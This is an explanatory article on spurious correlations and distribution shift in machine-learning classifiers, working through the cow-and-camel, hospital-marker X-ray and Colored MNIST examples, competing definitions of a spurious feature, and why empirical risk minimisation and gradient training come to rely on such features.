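# Spurious correlations and distribution shift: why models fail when a correlation in the training data reverses

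## Background: classifiers, features and correlations in training data

A machine-learning model makes predictions from patterns in its training examples. Some of these patterns hold wherever the model is later used, but others are accidents of how the examples were collected. An accidental pattern of this kind is called a spurious correlation, which is roughly a link between a property of the input and the right answer that exists in the training data but may not exist in use. A model that relies on such a link can do very well while the link holds, then fail badly on data where it is absent or reversed. Distribution shift is any difference between the training data and the data the model is later used on.

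*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from hospitals new to it. The network had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the network could guess reasonably well from the hospital alone. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) compares such models with a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues in its trainer's posture.

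### Classifiers, features and loss

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "camel". Usually it computes a probability for every label and returns the most probable one. A feature is any property of the input that the answer could depend on, such as the colour of the background, the outline of the animal, or the presence of the word "never" in a sentence. Developers don't have to specify features in advance for a neural network. The network receives raw pixels or words, and training adjusts its internal calculations until most of its answers are correct. Developers learn which features the answers depend on only if they examine the network after training.

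Training requires labelled examples, that is, pairs of an input x and its correct label y. It also requires a loss function, which turns each prediction into a number measuring how bad the prediction is. The simplest is the zero-one loss: 1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right one. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines the empirical risk of a classifier f as its average loss over the n training examples:

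R(f) = (1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) searches a family of functions for the one that makes this average smallest. It is the usual way to train a classifier, and most methods proposed against spurious correlations modify it.

In practice developers replace the zero-one loss with a smoother one, because a count of errors changes in jumps and doesn't show which small adjustment would help. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. This loss is about 0.01 when the probability is 0.99, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. The training program picks an example or a small batch at random, computes the gradient (the direction in which changing the model's parameters would raise the loss fastest), and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. It repeats this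 with other examples many thousands of times.

The formula contains only predictions and labels. Every example has the same weight, 1/n, and a correct answer lowers the average by the same amount whether the model used the animal or the grass behind it. Jiang and colleagues give this as one reason models are sensitive to spurious correlations, because the optimisation does not distinguish the background from the animal, so the model may come to rely on the background if it correlates with the label.

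### Why developers test on held-out data

A low average loss on the training examples is weak evidence that a classifier works. A program that stored 1,000 photographs with their labels would score 100% on those photographs but could not classify any others. *Supervised Classification* (2017), an overview of the field, calls it a "major mistake" to build a classifier from all the available samples and then estimate its error on the same samples, and notes that practitioners still do this. To avoid this mistake, developers split the data at random into a training set, which they use to train the classifier, and a test set, which they keep out of training. They report the classifier's accuracy on the test set.

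A held-out score estimates how well a classifier will perform, on average, on new examples from the same distribution as its training data. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* splits the expected error on such examples (the "true error") into the error on the training examples plus the generalisation gap, which is the amount by which the training error understates the true error. Memorising the training examples makes this gap large, and held-out data reveal it because the memorised answers do not help there. The usual assumption is that all examples, including future ones, are independent and identically distributed ("i.i.d."), meaning that they are drawn independently from the same distribution. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a good held-out score as a kind of contract about the model's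 average performance on future data from the training distribution. Such a score does not guarantee performance on data from other distributions.

Randomly splitting a dataset gives the training and test sets the same distribution, but data the model encounters later may have a different one. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. This made the two sets more alike, but it also discarded information about which patterns stay the same from one writer to the next, which is needed to separate a stable correlation from an accidental one.

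### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Developers build many classifiers by pretraining a network on a very large body of data, then fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for the task at hand. For language models, the pretraining task comes from the text itself, for example predicting the next word, so nobody has to label the data. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) gives the example of classifying the opinion in a comment from a travel website. A pretrained network converts the comment into a series of numerical vectors, and a small classifier on top of it converts the vectors into "positive", "negative" or "neutral". Fine-tuning on labelled comments adjusts both parts, or only the small classifier.

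Fine-tuning is attractive because it needs only a modest number of labelled examples. According to *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025), starting from a pretrained model often speeds up training and improves generalisation on the target task, and can help prevent overfitting when the dataset is small. But fine-tuning is still ERM, with fewer examples and a better starting point. If the labelled comments contain an accidental correlation (say, most of the negative ones mention an airport), using it still lowers the average loss.

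### Cows and camels

Pictures of cows and camels are the standard illustration of the problem. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave photographs of cows to a commercial image-tagging system. It tagged a cow on a pasture as "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its top five tags for a cow on a beach included "water", "beach" and "seashore" and not "cow". Their main study used images from automatic wildlife cameras, and the classifiers' error roughly doubled at locations absent from training. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a thought experiment in which most pictures of cows show green pastures and most pictures of camels show deserts. A network trained on these pictures could achieve a low error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige landscapes "camel", but it would then fail on easy pictures of cows on sand.

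In a hypothetical training set of 1,000 photographs, half show cows and half show camels. Of these, 950 have the usual background for their animal (grass for cows, sand for camels). An ordinary test set, drawn from the same source, has the same proportions. In a reversed test set, only 50 of 1,000 photographs have the usual background. One classification rule uses the background, labeling grass "cow" and sand "camel". A second rule uses the animal's shape and, for simplicity, is always right in this example.

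| Animal and background | Group | Photographs in training set and in ordinary test | Photographs in reversed test | Background rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | majority | 475 | 25 | right | right |
| Cow on sand | minority | 25 | 475 | wrong | right |
| Camel on sand | majority | 475 | 25 | right | right |
| Camel on grass | minority | 25 | 475 | wrong | right |
| **Accuracy on training set and on ordinary test** | | | | **95%** | **100%** |
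| **Accuracy on reversed test** | | | | **5%** | **100%** |

The division into groups, one for each combination of label and background, follows *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). The background agrees with the label in the majority groups and disagrees with it in the minority groups. These names refer to the training data, so cows on sand remain a minority group even in the reversed test, where they are numerous. Each photograph from a minority group is a counterexample to the background rule. In this example, shape is the core feature, meaning that it indicates the right label in every setting of interest, and background is the spurious feature.

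In *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on a numerical version of the cow and camel thought experiment. Five numbers represented the animal and five the background, and 95%, 97% or 99% of the animals appeared with their usual background, depending on the batch of data. For the test, they shuffled the backgrounds at random, which breaks the correlation without reversing it. In the batch with equal numbers of cows and camels, the ERM classifier got 47% of the test examples wrong, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A comparison classifier, trained on data with shuffled backgrounds, made no errors, so the animal numbers were sufficient for the task. The background numbers were a hundred times larger than the animal numbers, so a classifier needed very large weights to use the animal, and gradient training has difficulty reaching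 such weights. The simulation shows that ERM can rely on the background as in the thought experiment, but under conditions that heavily favour the background.

### Why the ordinary test gives no warning

Let p be the share of photographs with the usual background, A a classifier's accuracy on those photographs, and B its accuracy on the counterexamples. Its overall accuracy is then

accuracy = p × A + (1 − p) × B

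On the ordinary test p is 0.95. The background rule has A = 1 and B = 0, so its accuracy is 95%. A shape classifier that errs on one photograph in twenty, whatever the background, because the animal is far away or half hidden, has A = B = 0.95 and is also 95% accurate. On the reversed test, where p is 0.05, the background rule drops to 5% and the shape classifier stays at 95%. The ordinary score gives one equation with two unknowns, A and B, and changing B from 0 to 1 moves the score by only five points. A larger test set from the same source would not solve this, since even 100,000 photographs would only measure the 95% more precisely.

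If the shape classifier is right only 92% of the time, the background rule scores higher on the ordinary test, and a developer who picks the model with the best held-out score will pick the one that fails when the correlation reverses. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) warns that, without further assumptions, validation on data from the training distribution is not a reliable way to choose a model for data from another distribution. Results on public benchmarks are somewhat at odds with this warning. An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, reports that accuracy figures do not carry over from one image dataset to another, even a similar one, but that the ranking of models largely does. When a correlation reverses, however, the ranking can reverse too.

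A developer could detect the problem by looking at the errors, since the ordinary test set contains 50 counterexamples and the background rule gets all of them wrong. Accuracy computed separately for each of the four groups would be 100% for two of them and 0% for the other two. The lowest of these figures, called the worst-group accuracy, is a common measure in the field because it reveals such failures. But computing it requires somebody to have thought of the background and recorded it for every test photograph. And if the source contains no counterexamples, the test set will contain none either, so computing accuracy by group will not reveal the problem.

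Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate that last situation with a toy dataset. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have separated the two classes by at least three features: shape, number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or location. It classified new images with the same arrangement well, but did no better than random guessing when location no longer matched shape, which showed that it had relied on location. Testing only on images with the original arrangement could not have revealed this. The network's design also mattered, because a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have used this shortcut.

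D'Amour and colleagues trained models with the same design and the same data, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which fixes the starting parameters and the order of the examples. The models had nearly equal held-out scores but behaved differently when tested on other kinds of input.

### Three questions

In the table the shape rule has the lower error, 0% against 5%, so a perfect minimiser of the error should choose it. Training arrives at the background rule instead partly because the background is, in the words of *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), "a very easy signal to use, and it barely hurts the loss". A large network can also remove the remaining 5% by memorising the 50 counterexamples one by one, which Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) examine in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*.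 Its training error is then zero as well, even though it has not learned to use shape in a way that would carry over to new photographs. This does not explain why classifiers rely on the background even in tasks where the shape is perfectly informative by itself, a question raised in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020).

A model can get the same score on a standard test whether it tells cows from camels by the animal or by the grass in the background, so the score doesn't show which rule it follows. Testing it on images with the backgrounds swapped does show this, but someone has to suspect the grass first to know to run that test.

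The model might have learned the shape rule instead if the data had contained more counterexamples. Fifty in 1,000 may be too few, and perhaps 200 would be enough. The number needed may depend on how hard the shape is to extract from the pixels and on whether the network has already learned about shapes in pretraining.

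## What makes a feature spurious, and what changes when the correlation reverses

In the example of cows and camels, everyone agrees that the background is the spurious feature. Other cases are harder, partly because researchers use the word "spurious" in different ways and often don't define it. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, went through 287 machine-learning papers and recorded what each one considered wrong with a spurious correlation. Only 12 relied on causation, which is what the word refers to in statistics. In 126 papers the complaint was that the correlation doesn't carry over to new data, in 104 that it is irrelevant to the task, in 80 that it could do harm, and in 53 that a human wouldn't use it. (Some papers made more than one complaint.)

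Four definitions of a spurious feature give different results for features such as a hospital's marker on an X-ray, the texture of an animal's skin, or a person's gender when the task is to classify hair colour.

### Not a cause of the label

Statisticians call a correlation between two variables spurious if it arose by chance or because a third variable influences both, rather than because one causes the other. Machine-learning papers still use versions of this definition. *Probing the Probes* (2025), for example, applies the term to any feature that helps to predict a concept without being causally necessary for it. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), which studies language-model agents that store and reuse memories, gives an example in which the third variable is the agent's situation. The situation influences both what the agent retrieves from memory and which action is right, so the memory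 and the right action are correlated even if the memory adds no information beyond what the situation shows.

This definition works for the hospital's marker, since a metal token on an X-ray doesn't cause pneumonia, but it works badly for symptoms. A shadow on the lung is an effect of pneumonia, yet doctors routinely diagnose the disease from such effects. If only causes of the label could be core features, a classifier that diagnosed pneumonia from the appearance of the lungs would be relying on a spurious feature. Bell and Wang give a similar example from nature. The size of the tide and the brightness of the night sky both depend on the phase of the moon, so each predicts the other although neither causes it. The correlation is spurious in the statistician's sense, but it is stable and could be useful.

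Whether a feature causes the label or the label causes the feature may depend on where the label came from. Arjovsky and colleagues present this as a dialogue between two students. One reports the view that the pixels of a handwritten digit are an effect of the digit the writer had in mind. The other objects that the label is whatever a human annotator wrote down after seeing the image, so the pixels cause the label. Either direction is also possible for X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) took their labels from radiologists' written reports in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, the study behind the metal token example. The shadow caused the label there, because a radiologist saw it and wrote "pneumonia". If the labels had come from a laboratory test, the same shadow would have been an effect. It would be odd to call the shadow a core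 feature in the first case and a spurious one in the second.

Arjovsky and colleagues also give a numerical example that shows what can really go wrong with effects. A quantity X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂:

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The best linear prediction of Y from both gives X₁ the weight 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ the weight σ²/(σ² + 1). If σ² is 10, these weights are 0.09 and 0.91, and if σ² is 20, they are 0.05 and 0.95. X₂, the effect of Y, is therefore by far the better predictor, but its correct weight depends on σ². When X₁ is the only predictor, its weight is always 1. X₂ is a problem only because its relation to Y can change, and it would be good evidence if that relation were fixed.

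Causal reasoning is still useful for screening variables. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) includes a checklist for developers to flag variables that are unlikely to cause the outcome but may accompany it because of workflow or institutional habits, such as an instrument that surgeons use mainly at one stage of a disease. A flagged variable isn't necessarily unreliable, but it is worth testing.

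### Unused by the classifier that does best in the worst setting

Arjovsky and colleagues' own informal definition is about stability: a correlation is spurious if we don't expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* makes this exact. Take a family of distributions 𝔻, one for each setting in which the classifier may have to work, and let L_D(h) be the error of classifier h on distribution D. The robust classifier is

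h* = the h that minimises the maximum of L_D(h) over all D in 𝔻

The features that h* uses are the core features (the paper says "invariant"), and all others are spurious.

Which feature is spurious depends on the family. Suppose fog hides many of the animals, so shape gives the right answer for only 75% of photographs. The background agrees with the label in 80% of the photographs from one country and 90% of those from another. If the family consists of these two countries, the background rule is right at least 80% of the time and the shape rule only 75%. The robust classifier therefore uses the background, which makes it the core feature and shape the spurious one. If the family also includes a third country, where the background agrees with the label in only 10% of photographs, the background rule's worst-case accuracy drops to 10% and the shape rule becomes the best choice. No mixture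 of the two rules can beat the shape rule's worst-case accuracy of 75%, because the background carries no information on average over the 90% country and the 10% country.

Geirhos and colleagues objected to classifiers that recognise objects by texture, such as fur or skin, arguing that human vision relies on shape. Bell and Wang are sceptical of arguments from human vision because most psychological research uses Western, well-educated participants, and some findings about visual perception differed substantially in other societies. The range of settings in which a model has to work is a clearer test of whether texture is spurious. An elephant's skin identifies it well in photographs, so texture may be a core feature for a wildlife camera. It is spurious for an app that also has to recognise pencil sketches, and researchers do test photograph classifiers on hand-drawn sketches.

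Bell and Wang object to definitions of this kind mainly because researchers rarely specify the family of distributions. The family can't include every conceivable distribution, because any correlation fails in some distribution, and every feature would then be spurious. Phrases like "natural shifts" or "real-world scenarios" don't specify the family either, since a correlation may hold after a move to a different city but not to a different continent.

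### Changeable without changing the label

A more direct test for text is to change the feature and see whether the right answer changes. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, give an example from film reviews. The words "Spielberg" and "wonderful" are both correlated with positive reviews, "Spielberg" because reviewers like many of Steven Spielberg's films. Replacing "wonderful" could easily change whether a reader calls the review positive, but replacing "Spielberg" with another director's name would not.

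Wang and Culotta asked human annotators to sort words into spurious and genuine ones, and two annotators agreed 96% of the time. To estimate a word's effect from data, they matched each sentence containing the word with the sentence without it that had the most similar context. With labels of +1 and −1, the estimated effect is the average difference in label between the sentences and their matches. A positive sentence containing "refreshing" matched a nearly identical negative sentence containing "rare", a difference of 2. A positive sentence praising work "under the direction of spielberg" matched another positive sentence about somebody called Kevin, a difference of 0. Because good matches don't always exist, Wang and Culotta trained a second classifier on this average and other measurements, including how similar the matches were. It separated spurious from genuine words moderately to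 fairly well.

The swap test gives sensible answers for the hospital's marker (moving the token doesn't change the diagnosis) and for gender (a blond man and a blonde woman are both correctly labeled "blond"). It is best suited to labels that people assign by looking at the input. If the label is a laboratory result, editing the X-ray can't change it, so every feature of the image would count as spurious, including the shadow on the lung. The test can also wrongly count redundant evidence as spurious. A review containing both "wonderful" and "masterpiece" stays positive if it loses either word, though both are signs of approval.

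A feature can also pass this test without being harmful. Wang and Culotta point out that relying on "Spielberg" often doesn't reduce accuracy when the training and test reviews come from the same source. It becomes a problem when Spielberg makes a bad film and his name appears in negative reviews.

### Present only because of how the data were collected

Many researchers think of spurious correlations as artefacts of the dataset. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) traces them to selection bias, including over-represented groups and random variation in small samples. A chance correlation in a small sample tends to disappear in a larger one.

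*UNMASK* (2026), a study of text classifiers, uses "data artifact" and "spurious correlation" as synonyms and defines them purely statistically. An attribute a is spuriously correlated with a label y if P(y | a) ≠ P(y), meaning that the label is more or less likely in the training data when the attribute is present. This definition alone is much too broad, since it also covers the correlation between a cow's shape and the label "cow", but it is useful for listing candidates. *UNMASK* then examines which candidates the trained model relies on, which may be only a few.

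Gender and hair colour are a good test of the artefact definition. Researchers often use celebrity portraits in which blonde hair goes with being a woman, and treat gender as the spurious feature. The choice of celebrities doesn't explain the whole correlation, because a much weaker version exists among white British adults. *Genome-wide study of hair colour in UK Biobank* (Morgan, Pairo-Castineira and colleagues, 2018) covers the natural hair colour of about 343,000 of them. Blonde hair was reported by 12.7% of the women and 10.0% of the men, and black hair by 1.5% of the women and 7.4% of the men. People may misreport their own hair colour, but instrument measurements also found that women's hair is lighter on average. A perfectly representative sample of that population would therefore contain the correlation. Sex may also be one of the causes of hair colour, in which case gender wouldn't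 be spurious by the causal definition either. Gender is still a bad feature to rely on when the hair is visible in the picture.

The hospital's marker is a mixed case. Zech and colleagues combined scans from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of which showed pneumonia, with scans from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 1.2% of which did. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it (guessing gives 0.5). Ranking the scans by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on scans from both sources reached 0.931 on new scans from those sources, but 0.815 on scans from Indiana.

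Some of the difference between the hospitals came from labelling, because the software that processed Mount Sinai's reports counted a scan as positive more readily. But part of it was real, because most of the Mount Sinai scans showed inpatients who were too unstable to travel to the radiology department. That would presumably be true of next year's patients too, so the correlation could keep helping a model used only at these two institutions. Covering up the metal token would not have removed the feature. The researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, and on average 36 of them were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

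To check that the difference in prevalence was responsible, they drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from each source, keeping the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. When the rate was 5% at both sources, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new scans from those sources and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on scans from those sources and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 patients there had pneumonia. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes models that similarly lost half of their predictive performance on scans from other hospitals. Models trained on data from a single region also did badly elsewhere, although the researchers had expected such data to contain fewer spurious correlations.

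Zech and colleagues also mention a feature that makes a model useless even though it isn't an artefact. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a tube. Because this is ordinary medical practice, a model that detected tubes might do well at many hospitals. In an emergency department, however, it would miss the patients who haven't been treated yet, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

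Of the four definitions, the one based on the worst setting handles these cases best, provided the developer names the settings. It also fits the earlier description of a core feature as one that indicates the right label in every setting of interest. The chest tube is spurious if the settings include an emergency department, and gender is spurious if they include groups with many blond men. The developer chooses the settings, but once they are fixed, anyone with data from them can check whether a feature still indicates the right label. Bell and Wang's conclusion that spuriousness is in the eye of the beholder therefore seems a little too strong.

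### Covariate, label and concept shift

In symbols, a distribution shift is a change in P(X, Y), the joint distribution of inputs and labels. There are two ways to factor it:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

The common kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X), how often each input occurs | P(Y \| X) | More of the cows stand on beaches |
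| Label shift | P(Y), how often each label occurs | P(X \| Y) | Pneumonia becomes more common but looks the same on a scan |
| Concept shift | P(Y \| X), the right label for a given input | Possibly P(X) | A forum tightens its rules, so moderators now reject comments they used to allow |

In the earlier example with 1,000 photographs, the reversal was a covariate shift. The number of photographs of cows on sand rose from 25 to 475, but the correct label for such a photograph was still "cow". Since the animal's shape fully determines the label, P(Y | X) is 0 or 1 for every photograph, whatever the background, and the reversal can't change it. It wasn't a label shift, because half of the animals were cows in both sets.

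For a model that uses only the background, the same reversal is a concept shift, because the probability of "cow" given grass was 95% in training and 5% in the reversed set. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses an example of waterbirds and landbirds in front of water or land. It treats the shift as a change in the proportions of groups, with P(Y | X) fixed. It also defines the spurious feature as one whose relation to the label, P(Y | feature), differs between settings, while the core feature's relation to the label stays the same.

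Under a covariate shift where the core feature fully determines the label, one rule is right both before and after the reversal, and it has the lowest possible error on the training data. Networks still often fail to find it because of how gradient training works. If the core feature doesn't fully determine the label, the best rule for the training data can be one of the worst for the reversed data.

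### When following the spurious feature is optimal

Arjovsky and colleagues built a dataset called Colored MNIST in which exactly this happens. They made it from the MNIST digits in three steps:

1. Give each image a provisional label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label at random in 25% of the images. The result is the final label.
3. Colour the image red if the final label is 1 and green if it is 0, but use the wrong colour for a certain share of images. This share is 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

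The shape of the digit therefore agrees with the final label 75% of the time in both training and test. The colour agrees with it 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, or 85% on average, but 10% of the time in the test. Because the colour is assigned after the labels are flipped and depends on the final label, it carries information about which labels were flipped that the digit does not.

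What is the best prediction for an image from the training distribution? Write s = +1 if the shape points to label 1 and s = −1 if it points to label 0, and define c in the same way for the colour. Let a be the share of images in which the shape agrees with the label, and b the same share for the colour. The two labels are about equally common, and the colour errors are independent of the shape errors once the label is given. Bayes' rule then says that the evidence adds up on the scale of log-odds (natural logarithms):

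log [P(label 1) / P(label 0)] = s × log [a / (1 − a)] + c × log [b / (1 − b)]

With a = 0.75, the shape contributes log 3, or 1.10. With b = 0.85, the colour contributes log 5.67, or 1.73. The colour therefore outweighs the shape by 0.63 when they indicate different labels. Since both give the same prediction when they agree, the rule with the lowest error always follows the colour.

| | Share of training images | Colour gives the right label | Share of reversed test images | Colour gives the right label |
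|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour agree | 67.5% | 94% | 30% | 25% |
| Shape and colour conflict | 32.5% | 65% | 70% | 4% |
| **All images** | **100%** | **85%** | **100%** | **10%** |

The shape rule scores 75% on both sets. It loses by ten points in training and wins by 65 on the reversed test.

The table also shows that this reversal is a concept shift. In training, an image whose shape points to 1 and whose colour points to 0 has the label 0 with a probability of 65%. In the reversed test, that probability is only 4%. P(X) changes too, since conflicts between shape and colour become more than twice as common, and a developer could notice this in a batch of unlabelled test images. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) uses a summary of a set of inputs to detect an unfamiliar environment, and switches between models accordingly. Its method nearly kept the higher accuracy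 on familiar data while matching the shape-only model on the reversed data. A classifier that judges one image at a time can't do this, and must give up accuracy on either the familiar or the reversed data.

More training data or a better optimiser wouldn't help here, because a model minimises the average loss by following the colour. Some formal definitions don't cover this case. Liu and colleagues require a core feature to preserve nearly all of the information about the label in every environment. The digit's shape doesn't meet this condition, since predicting from it gives 25% errors in an environment where predicting from the colour gives 10%.

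Colour can also matter when it is the weaker feature. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* reduces Colored MNIST to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and calculates the best predictors on a scale from −1 to 1. In one version, shape is right 90% of the time and colour 80% or 75%. The predicted label always follows the shape, but the output is 0.94 when the colour agrees and 0.45 when it conflicts. If the correlation then reverses, accuracy stays the same, so accuracy alone would not reveal the model's reliance on colour. The squared loss nearly doubles, however, because the model is now more confident on the examples it is more likely to get wrong.

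For features with continuous values, *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* gives a similar result. Let the core feature equal the label (+1 or −1) plus normally distributed noise with variance σ²_core, and the spurious feature the label plus independent noise with variance σ²_sp. The optimal classifier is the sign of

x_core / σ²_core + x_sp / σ²_sp

(The paper prints σ where the calculation gives σ².) Any noise in the core feature makes the spurious one useful, even if the spurious one is much noisier. As σ_core goes to zero, the weight of the core feature grows without limit and the spurious feature stops affecting the optimal classifier. Noise can therefore only explain why a model relies on a background if the task's core feature is imperfect.

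### What ordinary training does on Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues trained a small network on the two training environments together, using ERM. Over ten runs, it averaged 87.4% on the training environments and 17.1% on the test set, where the correlation was reversed. A network that saw the same images in greyscale scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% on the test set, so the shapes were easy enough to learn.

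These figures are slightly above the 85% and 10% of the colour rule. No rule can average more than 85% on fresh images from the training environments, so the network appears to have memorised some of its training images to reach 87.4%. *Fishr* (2021), which describes the same set-up, reports 501 passes through the training data, which may well be enough for that. The network scored 17.1% on the reversed test, so it did not follow the colour every time. Following the shape in about one of every nine images where shape and colour conflict would give a score of about 17%.

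*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), a large comparison of training methods, reports that ERM scored 10.0% on the reversed environment, exactly as the calculation predicts. For that result, the experimenters chose among trained models using held-out data from the training environments. When they chose using data from the reversed environment, ERM scored 30.0%, still far below the accuracy a model can reach using shape alone.

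The same comparison used each of the three environments in turn as the test set. When the experimenters trained on the 90% environment and the reversed one, the colour agreed with the label in 50% of the training images on average, so it could not help predict the label. ERM then scored 73.2% on the remaining environment, about what shape alone can give. With the 80% environment and the reversed one in training, the average agreement was 45%, and ERM scored 72.7%. So the network used whichever feature predicted the label better in the pooled data, rather than always favouring colour.

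*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a simulated version of the task and varied how often the colour agreed with the label, from 50% to 98% of the training examples. As the agreement rose, ERM's training accuracy climbed towards 99% and its accuracy on the reversed test fell to 14%, while the shape rule's accuracy stayed near 85% on both.

These experiments are good evidence that ERM relies on the more predictive feature when two features disagree. We can infer little from them about photographs of cows, where no one has flipped a quarter of the labels and the animal's shape is nearly always enough to identify it.

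### Why ambiguous data cannot settle which rule is meant

Suppose now that every cow in the training data stands on grass and every camel on sand. The shape rule and the background rule both fit these data perfectly, so no algorithm, however clever, can work out from the data alone that the task is about animals.

Imagine two developers. Anna wants to sort photographs by animal, and Ben wants to sort them by landscape. Anna assigns label 1 to cows and label 2 to camels, and Ben assigns label 1 to grass and label 2 to sand. They happen to use the same 1,000 photographs, so their labelled datasets are identical, and so are the classifiers they get from the same algorithm. (If the algorithm involves chance, let them use the same random seed.) Now both of them test the classifier on cows on sand and camels on grass. For each of these photographs, Anna's right answer is Ben's wrong answer. It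 follows that

Anna's accuracy + Ben's accuracy = 100%

If the classifier is right 90% of the time for Anna, it is right 10% of the time for Ben, and no algorithm can be right more than 50% of the time for both. This limit doesn't depend on how the algorithm works or how many photographs of the same kind it is given. It applies equally to ERM, to any method proposed as a replacement, and to a person who sees only the photographs and the numbers 1 and 2.

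Most people who collect pictures of cows and camels care about the animals, so an algorithm that favours shapes will serve them well. But that preference has to come from somewhere other than the labelled examples, such as the network's design, its pretraining, a written instruction or a few counterexamples. The convolutional network that couldn't use location to tell stars from moons had such a preference built in, which would have made it the wrong network for someone who wanted to classify locations.

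If one of the features is always right, a single correctly labelled example on which the features disagree is enough to show which one. A cow on sand with the label 1 fits Anna's rule but not Ben's. However, one such example in a thousand may not change what a network learns.

When features are noisy, even many counterexamples may not reveal which feature is spurious. In the pooled training data of Colored MNIST, the shape is right and the colour wrong in about 11% of the images, and the opposite holds in about 21%. Arjovsky and colleagues produced these data by basing the label on the shape, flipping 25% of the labels, and then adding the colour. But basing the label on the colour, flipping 15% of the labels, and then choosing digits that agree with the final label 75% of the time would give the same proportions, so the pooled data can't be used to determine which method produced them.

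The only hint that colour is the spurious feature comes from comparing the separate training environments. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other, while shape agrees 75% of the time in both. Invariant risk minimisation, the training method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, relies on this difference, and shuffling the two environments together removes it. Even with separate environments, one has to assume that a feature stable across them will be stable in new ones. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* points out that a small range of environments is generally not enough to identify the rule that holds across a broad class of them, unless the environments meet further conditions.

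## Why gradient training uses a spurious feature it does not need

In Colored MNIST, using the colour lowers the training error, but networks classifying cows and camels often use the background even though the animal's shape is nearly always enough. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* identifies two causes by studying tasks that are as easy as possible. A spurious feature can let a classifier fit the training data with smaller weights. Gradient descent also picks up any correlation in its first steps and then takes an extremely long time to lose it.

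### A puzzle with four points

The simplest version of the task describes each photograph by two numbers. The core feature x_core is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, so it always equals the label y. The spurious feature x_sp is +B on grass and −B on sand, where B sets its scale. Its sign matches the label in a fraction p of the training photographs. Every photograph falls on one of four points, one for each combination of animal and background.

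A linear classifier computes a score

h(x) = w_core × x_core + w_sp × x_sp

and predicts "cow" if the score is positive and "camel" if it is negative. Its margin on an example is y × h(x), which is positive when the prediction is right and grows with the classifier's confidence. Doubling both weights doubles every margin without changing a single prediction, so the scale has to be fixed somehow. The usual convention is to require a margin of at least 1 on every training example. Many sets of weights meet this requirement, and the maximum-margin classifier is the one with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Its boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training points.

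Training can produce this classifier without an explicit penalty on large weights. When a linear classifier can separate the training examples, gradient descent on the usual losses approaches the maximum-margin solution under fairly mild conditions, given unlimited time.

On the four points, the requirements are

w_core + B × w_sp ≥ 1 (usual background)

w_core − B × w_sp ≥ 1 (counterexamples)

Adding the two requirements shows that w_core must be at least 1, and w_core = 1 with w_sp = 0 satisfies both. Any weight on the background would increase the norm. The share p doesn't appear in the calculation, so one cow on sand among a million photographs is enough for the maximum-margin classifier to give the background zero weight. Without any counterexamples, the second requirement disappears, and for B = 1 the minimum-norm solution gives each feature a weight of 1/2.

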